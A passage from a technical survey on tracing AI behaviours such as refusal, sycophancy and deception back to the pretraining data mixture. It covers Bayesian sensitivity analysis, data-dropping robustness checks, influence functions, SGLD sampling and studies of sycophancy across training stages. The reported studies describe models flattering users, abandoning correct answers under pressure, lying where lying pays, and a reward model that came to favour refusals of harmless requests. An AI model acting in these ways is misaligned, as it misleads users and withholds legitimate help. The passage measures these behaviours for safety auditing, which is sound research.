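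The density-ratio neighbourhood avoids this explosion, but its worst-case derivative is not very informative. By Gustafson's formula, it equals half the average absolute deviation of the behaviour score across the posterior, which an auditor could calculate from the posterior samples without considering the prior. Gustafson objects that in large samples this measure does not depend on whether the data conflict with the prior, even though the choice of prior should matter precisely when they do.

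Even a density-ratio neighbourhood fails if the auditor wants to limit changes to the whole posterior instead of one average. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, divided the distance the posterior moves by the distance the prior moves. In their simplest example, the data are normal with an unknown mean, and the mean has a standard normal prior. If the n observations average zero, the worst ratio is √(n+1), or about 10 for 100 observations and 100 for 10,000. With d parameters, it grows as n^(d/2). Even in a small density-ratio neighbourhood, a prior can still rise by a fixed factor in a tiny region around the best-fitting parameters, which hardly changes the prior but changes the posterior a lot.

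Gustafson and Wasserman addressed this by allowing only priors from a restricted family. With normal priors of the same variance as the original, the sensitivity fell as 1/√n. But when they mixed the original prior with normal distributions of any variance, the sensitivity diverged again, even though this family also has few parameters. A normal distribution with a tiny variance is a spike, and a well-behaved neighbourhood needs to exclude such spikes.

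### Why a few domain shares behave better

A neighbourhood over five domain shares has only four free numbers, because the shares must add up to one. If L_k(w) is the loss on source k, changing the shares multiplies the posterior by exp(−nβ Σ p_k u_k L_k(w)) and rescales it. Two networks with the same loss on all five sources therefore keep the same relative probability, however differently they behave. The worst case is a norm of five covariances regardless of the network's size, though a bigger network may make those covariances harder to estimate.

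Mixing data also differs from mixing priors in a helpful way. Because the loss sits in an exponent, averaging two losses multiplies powers of the two likelihoods instead of adding the likelihoods. The same operation on priors is called geometric ε-contamination, and *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* lists it among the standard neighbourhoods. Gustafson and Wasserman found that, with a normal model and a normal starting prior, geometric mixing with any normal distribution gave a sensitivity that fell as 1/n, while ordinary mixing with the same distributions gave one that diverged. Geometric mixing isn't enough by itself, though, because its sensitivity also diverged when they let the priors vary freely.

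Even a small, well-behaved neighbourhood of priors can contain one that has a large effect. In *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis*, Maroufy and Marriott (2015) searched a convex set of priors with three free parameters, all with the same mean as the original prior. With 15 observations from a normal distribution, the worst prior in the set moved the posterior mean by 1.2 posterior standard deviations. They also started at the original prior and followed the direction in which the posterior mean changes fastest there. The largest shift they report along that path is 0.56 standard deviations, less than half the worst case. Similarly, an auditor who follows the steepest direction from the current training mixture may miss the most damaging mixture in the neighbourhood.

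Maroufy and Marriott's method also lets an analyst restrict the set to priors that agree with expert knowledge, such as a known quantile. Similarly, an analyst studying a training mixture could fix the share of code by policy, or limit Wikipedia text to the amount that exists. Each constraint makes the worst case smaller or leaves it unchanged, and is much easier to defend than an abstract choice of exponent.

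### Sensitivity that more data cannot remove

Training on more data does not in general make the choice of mixture unimportant, though it eventually does so for a sensible choice of prior. The difference arises because a prior enters the posterior once, while a mixture shift changes the same fraction of the data at any scale. In the one-weight model of the previous section, moving a fraction h of the data to a source with mean m moves the average weight by hm, whether the training set has a hundred examples or a billion.

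In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) found a similar divide in decision-making. A decision-maker has a posterior over unknown parameters and must choose an action whose loss depends on a future outcome. They can be wrong about the posterior or the likelihood, which here means the distribution of outcomes given the parameters. Gotoh and colleagues put a small neighbourhood around each and calculate how fast the worst-case expected loss rises as the neighbourhood grows.

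For a broad class of distance measures, both answers are standard deviations multiplied by the same constant:

- posterior sensitivity ∝ the standard deviation, across the posterior, of the expected cost given the parameters
- likelihood sensitivity ∝ the posterior average of the standard deviation of the cost given the parameters

Learning shrinks the posterior towards a single point, where the expected cost no longer varies, so posterior sensitivity falls to zero. Likelihood sensitivity remains because outcomes still vary when the parameters are known exactly.

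They illustrate this with a seller who must set a price without knowing exactly how demand responds to it. The best price under the original posterior is $5, with an expected revenue of $12.50. At that price their formulas give a posterior sensitivity of about 89 and a likelihood sensitivity of about 21. If further data cut the posterior variance to a quarter, the posterior sensitivity would halve, and with no uncertainty about the parameters it would be zero. The likelihood sensitivity would not change in either case.

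Their result is about outcomes after learning, so it doesn't directly measure sensitivity to the training mixture, but it does apply to the behaviour score. Suppose the four hypothetical networks from the previous section flatter users on 30%, 40%, 40% and 50% of prompts, and the cost is one when a reply flatters the user and zero otherwise. The standard deviation of the flattery rate across the networks is 7 points, while the standard deviation of the cost of a single reply, averaged over the networks, is 48 points. Enough data to single out one network would reduce the first figure to zero but barely change the second. The developer would then know exactly how often the model flatters users on the test prompts, but real users could still ask a different mix of questions and get much more flattery.

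### Removing the worst one percent

An auditor can also search individual examples, rather than sources, for the 1% of the training set whose removal would change a behaviour most. Economists have a practical method for this, which Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* to test whether published findings depend on a handful of observations. Checking every subset is impractical because a data set of 400 observations has about a billion subsets of size four, which would take 33 years to check at one second each.

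The approximation uses the derivative of the result with respect to each observation's weight to predict the effect of deleting that observation. The analyst sorts the derivatives, selects the most extreme ones up to the permitted fraction of the data, and sums them to get the predicted worst case. This takes one fit of the model, one quick calculation per observation and a sort.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. In the original estimate, access to credit lowered household profits by $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88. One household had a derivative of 4.95, enough to reverse the sign. When they removed it and reran the regression, the estimate became a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03. Some of the other results they examined survived the removal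 of 5% or even 10% of the data.

The second regression, refitted without the chosen set, doesn't rely on the approximation, so it gives a true lower bound on the worst case whatever set the method picks. A reversal proves that the conclusion is fragile, but if little changes, another set of the same size might still reverse it.

Broderick and colleagues' analysis uses the same mathematics as the five-source example. They define the noise as the root-mean-square of the derivatives, each multiplied by the number of observations, which is the p = 2 norm with single observations in place of sources. To first order, removing a fraction α of the data can change the result by at most √(α(1−α)) times the noise, or about a tenth of the noise for 1%. As the data set grows, the noise approaches a fixed value while standard errors shrink towards zero. A study's conclusion can therefore reverse when 1%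 of its data is removed, even if its standard error is very small, its model is correct and its data contain no gross outliers.

The original method needs an estimate that solves a set of equations, so it doesn't cover averages over posterior samples. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extended it to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard family of methods for drawing such samples. They write the derivative for each observation as a posterior covariance and estimate it from samples the analyst already has. In one of their studies, with 16,560 observations, a single MCMC run took a minute, so rerunning it for every way of removing 0.1% of the data would have taken about 10^48 years.

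These estimates contain sampling noise, and sorting them makes the problem worse. Some of the most extreme estimates are extreme only by chance, so selecting them tends to make the predicted worst case too large. Nguyen and colleagues measure the uncertainty by resampling their posterior draws and repeating the whole calculation 200 times. They resample in blocks of ten consecutive draws because neighbouring draws resemble each other. They call a conclusion fragile only if the entire resulting interval lies beyond the point where the conclusion changes. If the interval includes that point, they make no judgement and recommend drawing more samples. The method was accurate for simple models such as linear regression, but its results were mixed for hierarchical models, whose parameters depend on one another in layers.

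A language model is much less like linear regression than those hierarchical models are, and 1% of a two-trillion-token training set is 20 billion tokens. Checking the result by refitting also takes far more compute, because it requires another pretraining run instead of another regression.

### When examples mask one another

The approximation treats the effect of removing a group as the sum of the effects of removing its members. This fails when examples mask one another, meaning each seems unimportant because the others would have much the same effect without it.

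In a regression line through the origin, the derivative for an observation is its x-value times its residual, divided by the sum of all the squared x-values. Suppose an invented data set has 1,000 points at x = 1 and y = 0, and ten points at x = 100 and y = 100. The ten distant points pull the line very close to them, giving a slope of 0.99. Their residuals are therefore tiny relative to their y-values, which makes their derivatives tiny too. The approximation predicts that removing all ten would lower the slope to 0.98. Removing them actually lowers it to zero, a change about 100 times as large, although they make up less than 1% of the data.

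Here the approximation picks the right points, so refitting the line would expose the error. With noisier data, some of the 1,000 ordinary points could have residuals large enough that their derivatives exceed those of the ten distant points. The auditor would then remove those ordinary points, see little change and wrongly conclude that the slope was robust.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines failures of this kind of approximation. Earlier critics had found failures in data sets built by an adversary, or when the analyst removed more than 1% of the data. The paper looks for failures in natural data when the analyst removes a smaller fraction, the case the method was meant for. It also collects failures that earlier papers had reported but not investigated. Broderick and colleagues' method did badly on a variance parameter in a hierarchical model, possibly because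 a variance cannot be negative. In another hierarchical model, fitted with MCMC, the confidence interval for the predicted worst case contained the true value less often than it should have.

Masking can easily occur in web text, because the same story or argument can appear thousands of times in slightly different words. If a thousand retellings of one story all teach a model to deceive, removing any one of them may change nothing, and each one's derivative may be close to zero. Grouping near-copies before computing sensitivities would help the auditor find them, since their small effects would add up while the noise in unrelated groups partly cancelled. This would still underestimate the group's effect, because the derivative for a group is only the sum of its members' derivatives. Measuring the full effect would require training a model without the whole group.

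## Scoring refusal, sycophancy and deception so that they can be traced to pretraining

The behaviour score φ was given in the examples so far, but in practice an auditor has to build one. A poorly designed score can lead the auditor to blame the wrong source even if the covariance is exact.

The covariance formula accepts counts, so an auditor could have every sampled network answer 500 harmful requests, have a second model judge which replies are refusals, and use the percentage of refusals as the score. Classical influence functions can't use this score because their formula, as Kreer and colleagues present it, contains the score's gradient. A count of refusals has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the text of every reply unchanged. The classical formula therefore needs a smooth score instead, such as the loss on a chosen reply.

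### Four kinds of score

The score that takes the least compute is the loss on fixed replies. The auditor writes flattering answers to a set of prompts and records how well each network predicts them. But a network that is better at predicting assistant-style prose will have a lower loss on both flattering and candid answers, so a source that teaches this style would appear to cause flattery.

A log-probability gap removes much of this problem. It is the log-probability of a flattering reply minus that of a candid reply to the same prompt, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. The gap can still mislead if the model would write neither reply. Yao and colleagues checked for this on multiple-choice questions by letting each model continue writing. For nearly every model, the answer letter it wrote matched the most probable letter at least 98.5% of the time, but the base Mistral model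 wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases.

A judged rate is the closest to what users experience, but also the noisiest of the four. If a network refuses about half of 500 requests and its replies are sampled randomly, chance gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The true rates of networks close to one trained model may vary much less than that. If their standard deviation is 0.5 points, the auditor needs roughly 20 times as many sampled networks to estimate a weak covariance as precisely as they could without this noise. Always taking the most probable next token removes the randomness, but then the score changes only when the reply to some prompt switches between refusal and compliance. The auditor should also use the same prompts for every network, so that differences in the prompts don't affect the scores.

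The judge also makes mistakes. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, had a person relabel 100 conversations that GPT-5 had labelled for sycophancy, and the two agreed on 88%. Suppose a judge mislabels 12% of sycophantic replies and 12% of the others. The measured rate is then 12% plus 0.76 times the true rate, which shrinks every sensitivity by 24% but doesn't change the ranking of sources. Errors that correlate with another feature of the text do more harm. If the judge tends to mistake long replies for sycophantic ones, a source that only makes replies longer will appear to cause sycophancy.

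The last option is to score the network's internal activations. Researchers average the activations over replies that show a behaviour and over replies that don't, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction. The score is how far the activations on new text lie along that direction. It is smooth and can be computed without generating replies, but it is useful only if the direction tracks the behaviour in every sampled network, and the auditor will normally have extracted the direction from just one.

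| Score | Sampling noise | Work for each network | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on fixed replies | None | One pass per reply | General skill at prediction also changes it |
| Log-probability gap | None | Two passes per prompt | The network might write neither reply |
| Judged rate | High | Writing and judging every reply | The judge's errors |
| Projection on an internal direction | None | One pass per text | The direction may track something else |

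An auditor can reasonably use a log-probability gap to search for influential sources, then measure the judged rate on the few models they have the budget to retrain.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

A training source can raise a model's refusal rate by teaching it to refuse everything or by teaching it to recognise dangerous requests. Distinguishing these effects requires scoring refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

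Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they reweighted their reward model's training data to weaken its preference for long, heavily formatted answers. They first used three scores, each measuring the loss on one kind of comparison, pooled across all subjects. In easy comparisons the better answer is also the more elaborate one, in hard comparisons it is the plainer one, and in the third kind both answers have the same style. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose. But on easy comparisons about harmless requests, where the model should prefer an answer to a refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. On easy comparisons about requests that should be refused, it fell only from 99.1% to 92.8%.

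They traced much of the loss of accuracy to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. To turn the model against long answers, the method had cut these pairs' average weight from 1 to 0.27. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3. A second attempt used 15 scores, with separate ones for requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, and reduced the loss to 1.7 points. But the gain on hard comparisons also fell, from 14.2 points to 10.2, and the loss on a second benchmark grew from 1.4 points to 4.3.

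Refusal is also hard to score in pretrained models, because a model that has never learned to act as an assistant may continue the text of a harmful request without refusing or answering. Its judged refusal rate could be near zero whatever the training mixture. The log-probability gap between a typical refusal opening and a typical compliant one would still vary from network to network, but an auditor would have to show that the gap predicts refusals after post-training.

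### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Sycophancy also needs at least two scores, one for deference (the model shifts its answer towards a claim stated alongside the question) and one for capitulation (the model drops its earlier answer because the user objects).

The obvious score for both is the share of answers that change, but this mixes two quantities that Yao and colleagues separate. The "gap" is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. The "push" is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

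The push is a better score for deference than a count of switched answers. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 on two networks, one with an original gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 4. The suggestion moves both equally, but only the first can switch. If a source makes a network more confident in its answers, an auditor who counts switches will therefore credit that source with reducing sycophancy, even though it would also make the network less likely to correct a wrong answer when a user rightly objects.

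The push toward a suggested answer also needs a baseline. Yao and colleagues included the sentence "One of the listed options is" followed by a letter, which endorses no option. It produced between half and all of the push they measured for a professor's recommendation. Much of what looks like deference is therefore the effect of repeating a letter, and the auditor should subtract that effect.

Measuring capitulation also requires a baseline, so Huang and Cai subtract the changes that follow a neutral remark. Even without pressure, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned the verdict they had written for it in 46% of cases at the end of its first pretraining stage.

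Sycophancy about facts may also differ from sycophancy about opinions. Baez and colleagues collected conversations in which a model gave in on a false claim, and others in which it left a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activations for one kind and tested it on the other, measuring how often it ranked a sycophantic reply above a candid one (50% is chance). In Gemma-3-12B the scores were 87% and 91%, only slightly lower than when the classifier was tested on the kind it was trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B they were 61% and 70%, compared with more than 90% when training and testing used the same kind. A single internal direction might therefore work as a score for both kinds of sycophancy in the Gemma model but not in the Llama one.

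### Telling deception from error

A false reply is deceptive only if the model could have given the true one, so a score that counts false replies can measure ignorance instead of deception. In an invented example, two networks answer 1,000 questions in a setting that rewards lying. The auditor also asks each question neutrally to find out which answers each network knows.

| | Network A | Network B |
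|---|---|---|
| Questions it answers correctly when asked neutrally | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, answered falsely when lying pays | 90 | 70 |
| False replies in total when lying pays | 190 | 370 |
| False replies as a share of all questions | 19% | 37% |
| Lies as a share of known answers | 10% | 10% |

The total assumes that a network with an incentive to lie also gets wrong the questions whose answers it hasn't learned. B has learned fewer answers than A and is no more deceptive, but its share of false replies is almost twice as high. If code data made networks forget medical facts, an audit based on false replies would wrongly identify code data as a cause of deception.

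The ratio in the last row of the table is a better score, and the covariance formula works for ratios as well as counts. The auditor has to repeat the neutral questions for every sampled network, because if the list of known answers came from only one, another network's wrong answer would count as a lie even if it didn't know the right one. The ratio would still miss deception by a network that also gives false answers to the neutral questions, because that network would be scored as not knowing the answers.

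Internal directions might help with such a network, but the evidence is mixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested five detectors of deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The detectors were trained on pairs of examples that had identical replies and differed only in the instruction to be honest or deceptive. On new scenarios of the same type, the best detector ranked a deceptive example above an honest one 99% of the time. In role-play scenarios where the replies also differed, the best detector did so 71% of the time. Earlier work reached 96% on the same role-play scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may explain part of the shortfall.

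The study also added the deception direction to the model's activations. This changed the model's verdicts on whether a transcript was deceptive, but a judge that scored the model's own replies from 1 to 10 found little change. An audit that used such a direction as φ could report a large effect on deception when the model's replies had hardly changed.

### Adding post-training to the formula

The auditor changes the pretraining mixture, but users meet the assistant that comes out of post-training. The covariance formula extends to this case if post-training simply adds a loss of its own, L_post(w), with some strength c:

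posterior(w) ∝ exp(−cL_post(w)) · exp(−nβL(w)) · π(w)

The last two factors are the pretraining posterior, which now acts as the prior for post-training. A mixture shift h multiplies this prior by exp(−nβhΔL(w)) and leaves the first factor alone. The quotient rule then gives the same result as before, with averages over the new posterior:

d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ Cov_post[φ, ΔL]

This applies the general identity, and nobody appears to have tested it on a language model. In principle, the auditor would sample networks from the combined posterior, score their behaviour as assistants, and measure their loss on raw forum text and on the original pretraining mixture.

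The earlier example of four networks shows why the change of posterior matters. Each network had a probability of 25%, and moving one percentage point of data to forum text raised average flattery by 0.5 points. Suppose post-training makes the two middle networks, B and C, more probable, so that the probabilities become 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Average flattery is still 40%, but the covariance has shrunk from −0.1 to −0.02, so the same shift towards forum text raises flattery by only 0.1 points. Comparing average flattery before and after post-training would not reveal that post-training had removed four fifths of the forums' influence. With other numbers, post-training could increase that influence.

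The derivation also assumes that L_post stays the same when the pretraining mixture changes. This fails in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own replies and a different pretrained model would write different ones. The derivative then has a second term, −c Cov_post[φ, dL_post/dh], which the auditor can't calculate from the pretraining losses.

### Why real fine-tuning may break the formula

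Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and reduces only the new loss. The pretraining mixture therefore affects the fine-tuned model only through those starting weights, apart from any effect it has on the post-training data.

In the one-weight model used earlier, pretraining on the shifted mixture gives a starting weight of hm. The fine-tuning loss (w − a)²/2 then pulls the weight towards a. Gradient descent for a time t ends at a + (hm − a)e^(−t), so the effect of the mixture shrinks from m to me^(−t). In the two-stage posterior, the effect shrinks to m · nβ/(nβ + c). The two results agree if the auditor chooses c to match the length of fine-tuning.

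With several weights, one value of c may not be enough. For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss curves equally along two directions, but the pretraining loss curves nine times as steeply along the first as along the second. If the two-stage posterior preserves half of the mixture's effect along the second direction, it preserves 90% along the first, because it still includes the pretraining loss, which penalizes movement more strongly along the first. Fine-tuning without that loss preserves the same fraction along both. If that fraction is half, the formula gives nearly twice the mixture's true effect on any behaviour that depends only on the first direction.

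The formula is more reliable for behaviours that fine-tuning doesn't affect. If the fine-tuning loss is completely flat along a direction in parameter space, and that direction doesn't interact with the others, both calculations preserve the full effect of pretraining. Keeping pretraining text in the fine-tuning data would also bring the model closer to the assumed posterior.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes a similar distinction between how a posterior around the current weights responds and what a network does when training continues. It adds that susceptibilities come with no independent training runs, so nobody can compare their size with the variation between runs. For a two-stage audit, the direct check would be to fine-tune each pretrained model several times.

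### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Two studies from late 2026 measured sycophancy at each stage of training, but not how sensitive it is to the pretraining mixture.

In October, Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 (which starts from the Llama-3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They showed the models each question from four multiple-choice sets, both alone and with a sentence recommending one of the options. These sentences varied in who made the recommendation, how reliable that person was and how strongly they worded it.

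Base models already responded more to some sources than others, and these differences mostly survived post-training. The study reports ten comparisons, such as whether a professor had more effect than a stranger who is usually wrong. Across five lineages and four data sets, the direction was the same in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. The size of the effect changed more. In the base models, a professor or the user moved the log-odds by about 1 more than a bare mention of the option. Post-training raised this gap to between 2 and 4 for OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same for the models built on Llama-3.1.

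Post-training also made every model more confident in its answers, widening the typical gap between its first and second choices by a factor of about 2 to 20. Released models could therefore switch answers less often even when a claim shifted that gap by the same amount, which may explain some of the disagreement in earlier research.

Capitulation showed a different pattern. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers divided the questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its answer. Only three base models could be tested, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter. On the main data set, these three gave up at most 20% of their answers in every group except Qwen2.5's two least firm. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.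 Supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce the behaviour. In the Tülu-3 lineage, capitulation was highest after supervised fine-tuning and fell with preference training, while in OLMo-2 it rose at every stage.

Pretraining is thus a plausible source of deference and of how a model ranks its sources. The base model shows little capitulation to a bare objection, so an audit of it would find little to trace. The pretraining mixture might still affect how readily fine-tuning instils this behaviour, but only the two-stage covariance or a full retraining test could show that. The evidence covers only single-letter answers and one round of objection.

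The November study, in which Yang and colleagues found most sycophancy in place before preference training, covered SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 and used longer written replies and AI judges. Averaging the results over the three models gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
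| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social flattery | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

On the opinion benchmark, 50% is neutral. The pretrained models scored 21.7 points above neutral and the released models 42.9, so about half of the final excess was there before post-training. For social flattery, most of the increase came with fine-tuning. Olmo 3's largest single rise in opinion agreement, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.

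Different objections may explain why the first row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly stood by their answers. Yang and colleagues had a model write rebuttals that argued for a specific wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and put half of them before the question. The Llama-3.1 base model, which both studies tested, abandoned 59% of its correct answers under these rebuttals. In Yao and colleagues' test, it switched on about half of the questions when the user named an alternative, but rarely when the user objected without naming one. The two results are compatible if pretraining teaches models to follow a suggested answer and post-training teaches them to abandon their answers when someone merely disapproves.

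Yang and colleagues then extracted a sycophancy direction from each released model and measured how far samples of its training data lay along it, to find the data responsible. Fine-tuning and preference data scored similarly on average in two of the three families, and preference data scored somewhat higher in Olmo 3. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring data sets in each family came from fine-tuning.

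This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. Adding the direction to the models' activations roughly doubled judged sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but barely changed it in Olmo 3. The highest-scoring data sets were full of words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a warm tone. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from other models trained on human preferences, so it may have passed on effects of preference training.

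Pretraining text scored below average on the sycophancy direction in all three families, and almost none of the sampled texts ranked among the most sycophantic. Yet the pretrained models agreed with users' opinions 72% of the time, so text that doesn't resemble sycophancy evidently helps produce it. A search for flattering passages could therefore miss important sources, whereas a covariance doesn't depend on whether the text resembles the behavior.

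Huang and Cai's results limit how detailed a pretraining audit can be. They tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions will make the released model give way, beyond what the released model's answers without pressure already predict. For six released models with shared bases, the base models scored at most 0.15, where 1 is perfect, while each model's own preference-trained checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. For example, Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant start from the same Llama-3.1 base, but on one moral question, the user's opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 and from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. The exceptions were models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, for which the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94. For most assistants, an auditor should therefore average a sycophancy score over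 many questions, and use the model's own later checkpoints to find the questions on which it gives way.

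## Estimating the sensitivities of a large network

The covariance formula requires a behaviour score from many networks drawn from the posterior, but an auditor usually has only one trained model. The usual solution is to generate the others by repeatedly nudging that model's weights, with enough noise to reach different weights and enough pull to keep the loss low.

### Sampling around one checkpoint

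Kreer and colleagues describe averages over the full posterior of a deep network as generally intractable. They replace the prior with a penalty on distance from the trained weights w*, which gives a localised posterior:

localised posterior(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here ‖w − w*‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, and γ sets how strongly the penalty holds samples near the checkpoint. The calculation excludes any other mode of the full posterior, however probable.

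The auditor draws samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A chain starts at w* and repeats this update:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/2)[nβ∇L_batch(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √η · ξ_t

L_batch is the loss on a small random batch of training data, η is the step size, and ξ_t is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight. The first term in the brackets pushes the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out. With a small enough step and a long enough chain, the fraction of steps the weights spend in each region is close to that region's probability under the localised posterior.

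At regular intervals, the auditor pauses the chain and measures the current network. This gives a behaviour score φ_t and a loss difference ΔL_t for each source. After N draws, usually pooled from several independent chains, the estimate for a source is

local sensitivity ≈ −nβ · (1/(N−1)) · Σ_t (φ_t − φ̄)(ΔL_t − ΔL̄)

where a bar marks the average over all draws. Kreer and colleagues call the version for single training examples the local Bayesian influence function. It doesn't require w* to be a minimum of the loss, so an auditor can also apply it to checkpoints saved during training.

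### What the settings change

The values of γ and nβ help define the distribution, so changing them changes the answer that even a perfect sampler would give.

In principle, n is the size of the training set, but researchers tune nβ as a single number and set it far below that size. Kreer and colleagues explain that the effective data set size of a network trained by gradient descent may not equal n. With nβ = 30 and two trillion training tokens, β is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

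The table gives settings from three groups. The third group's settings come from *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which uses Pythia, a family of small open language models trained on the Pile, a public text collection.

| Experiment | nβ | γ | γ/nβ | Chains × draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 3-million-parameter transformer | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4 × 200 |
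| Kreer and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 5 × 1,000 |
| Kreer and colleagues, fine-tuned Pythia-14M | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 4 × 300 |
| Gordon and colleagues, Pythia-14M | 3 | 300 | 100 | 4 × 100 |
| Gordon and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 300 | 30 | 4 × 100 |

The penalty shrinks the estimate more when the ratio γ/nβ is larger. If the loss is quadratic and the score changes linearly, the localised posterior keeps a fraction λ/(λ + γ/nβ) of the effect that passes through a direction in weight space with curvature λ. At a ratio of 100, it keeps half of the effect along a direction with curvature 100, but about 1% along a direction with curvature 1.

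This can reverse the ranking of two data sources. In an invented example, forum text raises flattery by 1 point per percentage point of data, entirely through a direction with curvature 1. Web text raises it by 0.2 points through a direction with curvature 100. With γ/nβ at 100, the estimates are 0.01 for forums and 0.1 for web text, so the auditor would investigate the wrong source. With γ/nβ at 0.1, the estimates are 0.91 and 0.2, which puts the sources in the correct order.

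Some shrinkage may be realistic, because gradient descent that stops after a limited time also moves little along the flattest directions. A penalised posterior could therefore describe real training better than an unpenalised one. But nobody has a rule for choosing the ratio that matches a given training run. Until someone does, an auditor should report the ratio with every estimate and check whether the ranking of sources holds when the ratio changes tenfold.

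### The classical influence function

The older method needs no sampling. It assumes that training ends at a minimum w*, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and works out how that minimum moves when the data change. After a mixture shift of size h, the new minimum satisfies

∇L(w) + h∇ΔL(w) = 0

Differentiating this at h = 0 gives H · dw/dh + ∇ΔL = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. Solving for dw/dh and applying the chain rule gives the classical influence function:

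dφ/dh = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ΔL

When H is invertible and nβ is large, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with mean w* and covariance matrix (nβH)⁻¹. This distribution is narrow enough that φ and ΔL are nearly linear across it, so their covariance is approximately ∇φᵀ(nβH)⁻¹∇ΔL. Multiplying by −nβ cancels the nβ and leaves the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues also derive the next term, which involves the curvatures of φ and ΔL. It is smaller by a factor of nβ, so the two methods agree when the posterior is narrow and differ when it is wide.

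A neural network usually breaks the assumption that H has an inverse. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might predict their product and have the loss (ab − 1)²/2. Doubling a and halving b leaves the prediction unchanged, so the minimum is a curve instead of a point. At a = b = 1, all four entries of the Hessian equal 1, so its determinant is zero and H⁻¹ does not exist.

The covariance does not have this problem. Suppose the score is the prediction ab, and a small share of the data moves to a source on which the best prediction is m instead of 1. The correct derivative of the score with respect to that share is m − 1. When nβ is large and γ/nβ = 0.1, the covariance under the localised posterior gives about 95% of this value.

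However, classical methods can handle this equally well with damping, a standard fix that adds a small number to each diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of their localised estimate is exactly this damped formula, with the penalty acting as the damping. Both methods therefore give a finite answer along a perfectly flat direction, but its size depends on the auditor's choice of γ. The covariance isn't necessarily informative just because it exists when the Hessian has no inverse.

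The covariance of the samples reflects information that the damped formula misses when the loss is flat at w* but rises further out. Suppose the loss along one direction is v⁴, which has zero curvature at v = 0. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, the rising loss confines the samples to a variance of about 0.0034. The damped formula uses only the curvature at v = 0, so it gives a variance of 1, about 300 times too large. But with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, values that several experiments have used, the penalty keeps the samples so close to v = 0 that the loss barely affects them, and the two methods agree almost exactly. In this example, sampling is more accurate only when nβ is large relative to γ. Real networks have steeper and flatter directions than v⁴, so the settings at which sampling would help are unknown.

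### Approximating the curvature

Even if the Hessian were invertible, it would be far too large to store. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, it has nearly eight quintillion entries. Classical methods therefore approximate it, and Kreer and colleagues consider EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) the state of the art.

EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Fisher information, which it estimates from gradients on outputs sampled from the model. It then ignores all interactions between layers, leaving one block for each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block as a Kronecker product of two matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Each has only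 a million entries, and inverting both is enough to invert the block. Finally, EK-FAC re-estimates the curvature along each direction given by this factorisation, which corrects part of the error.

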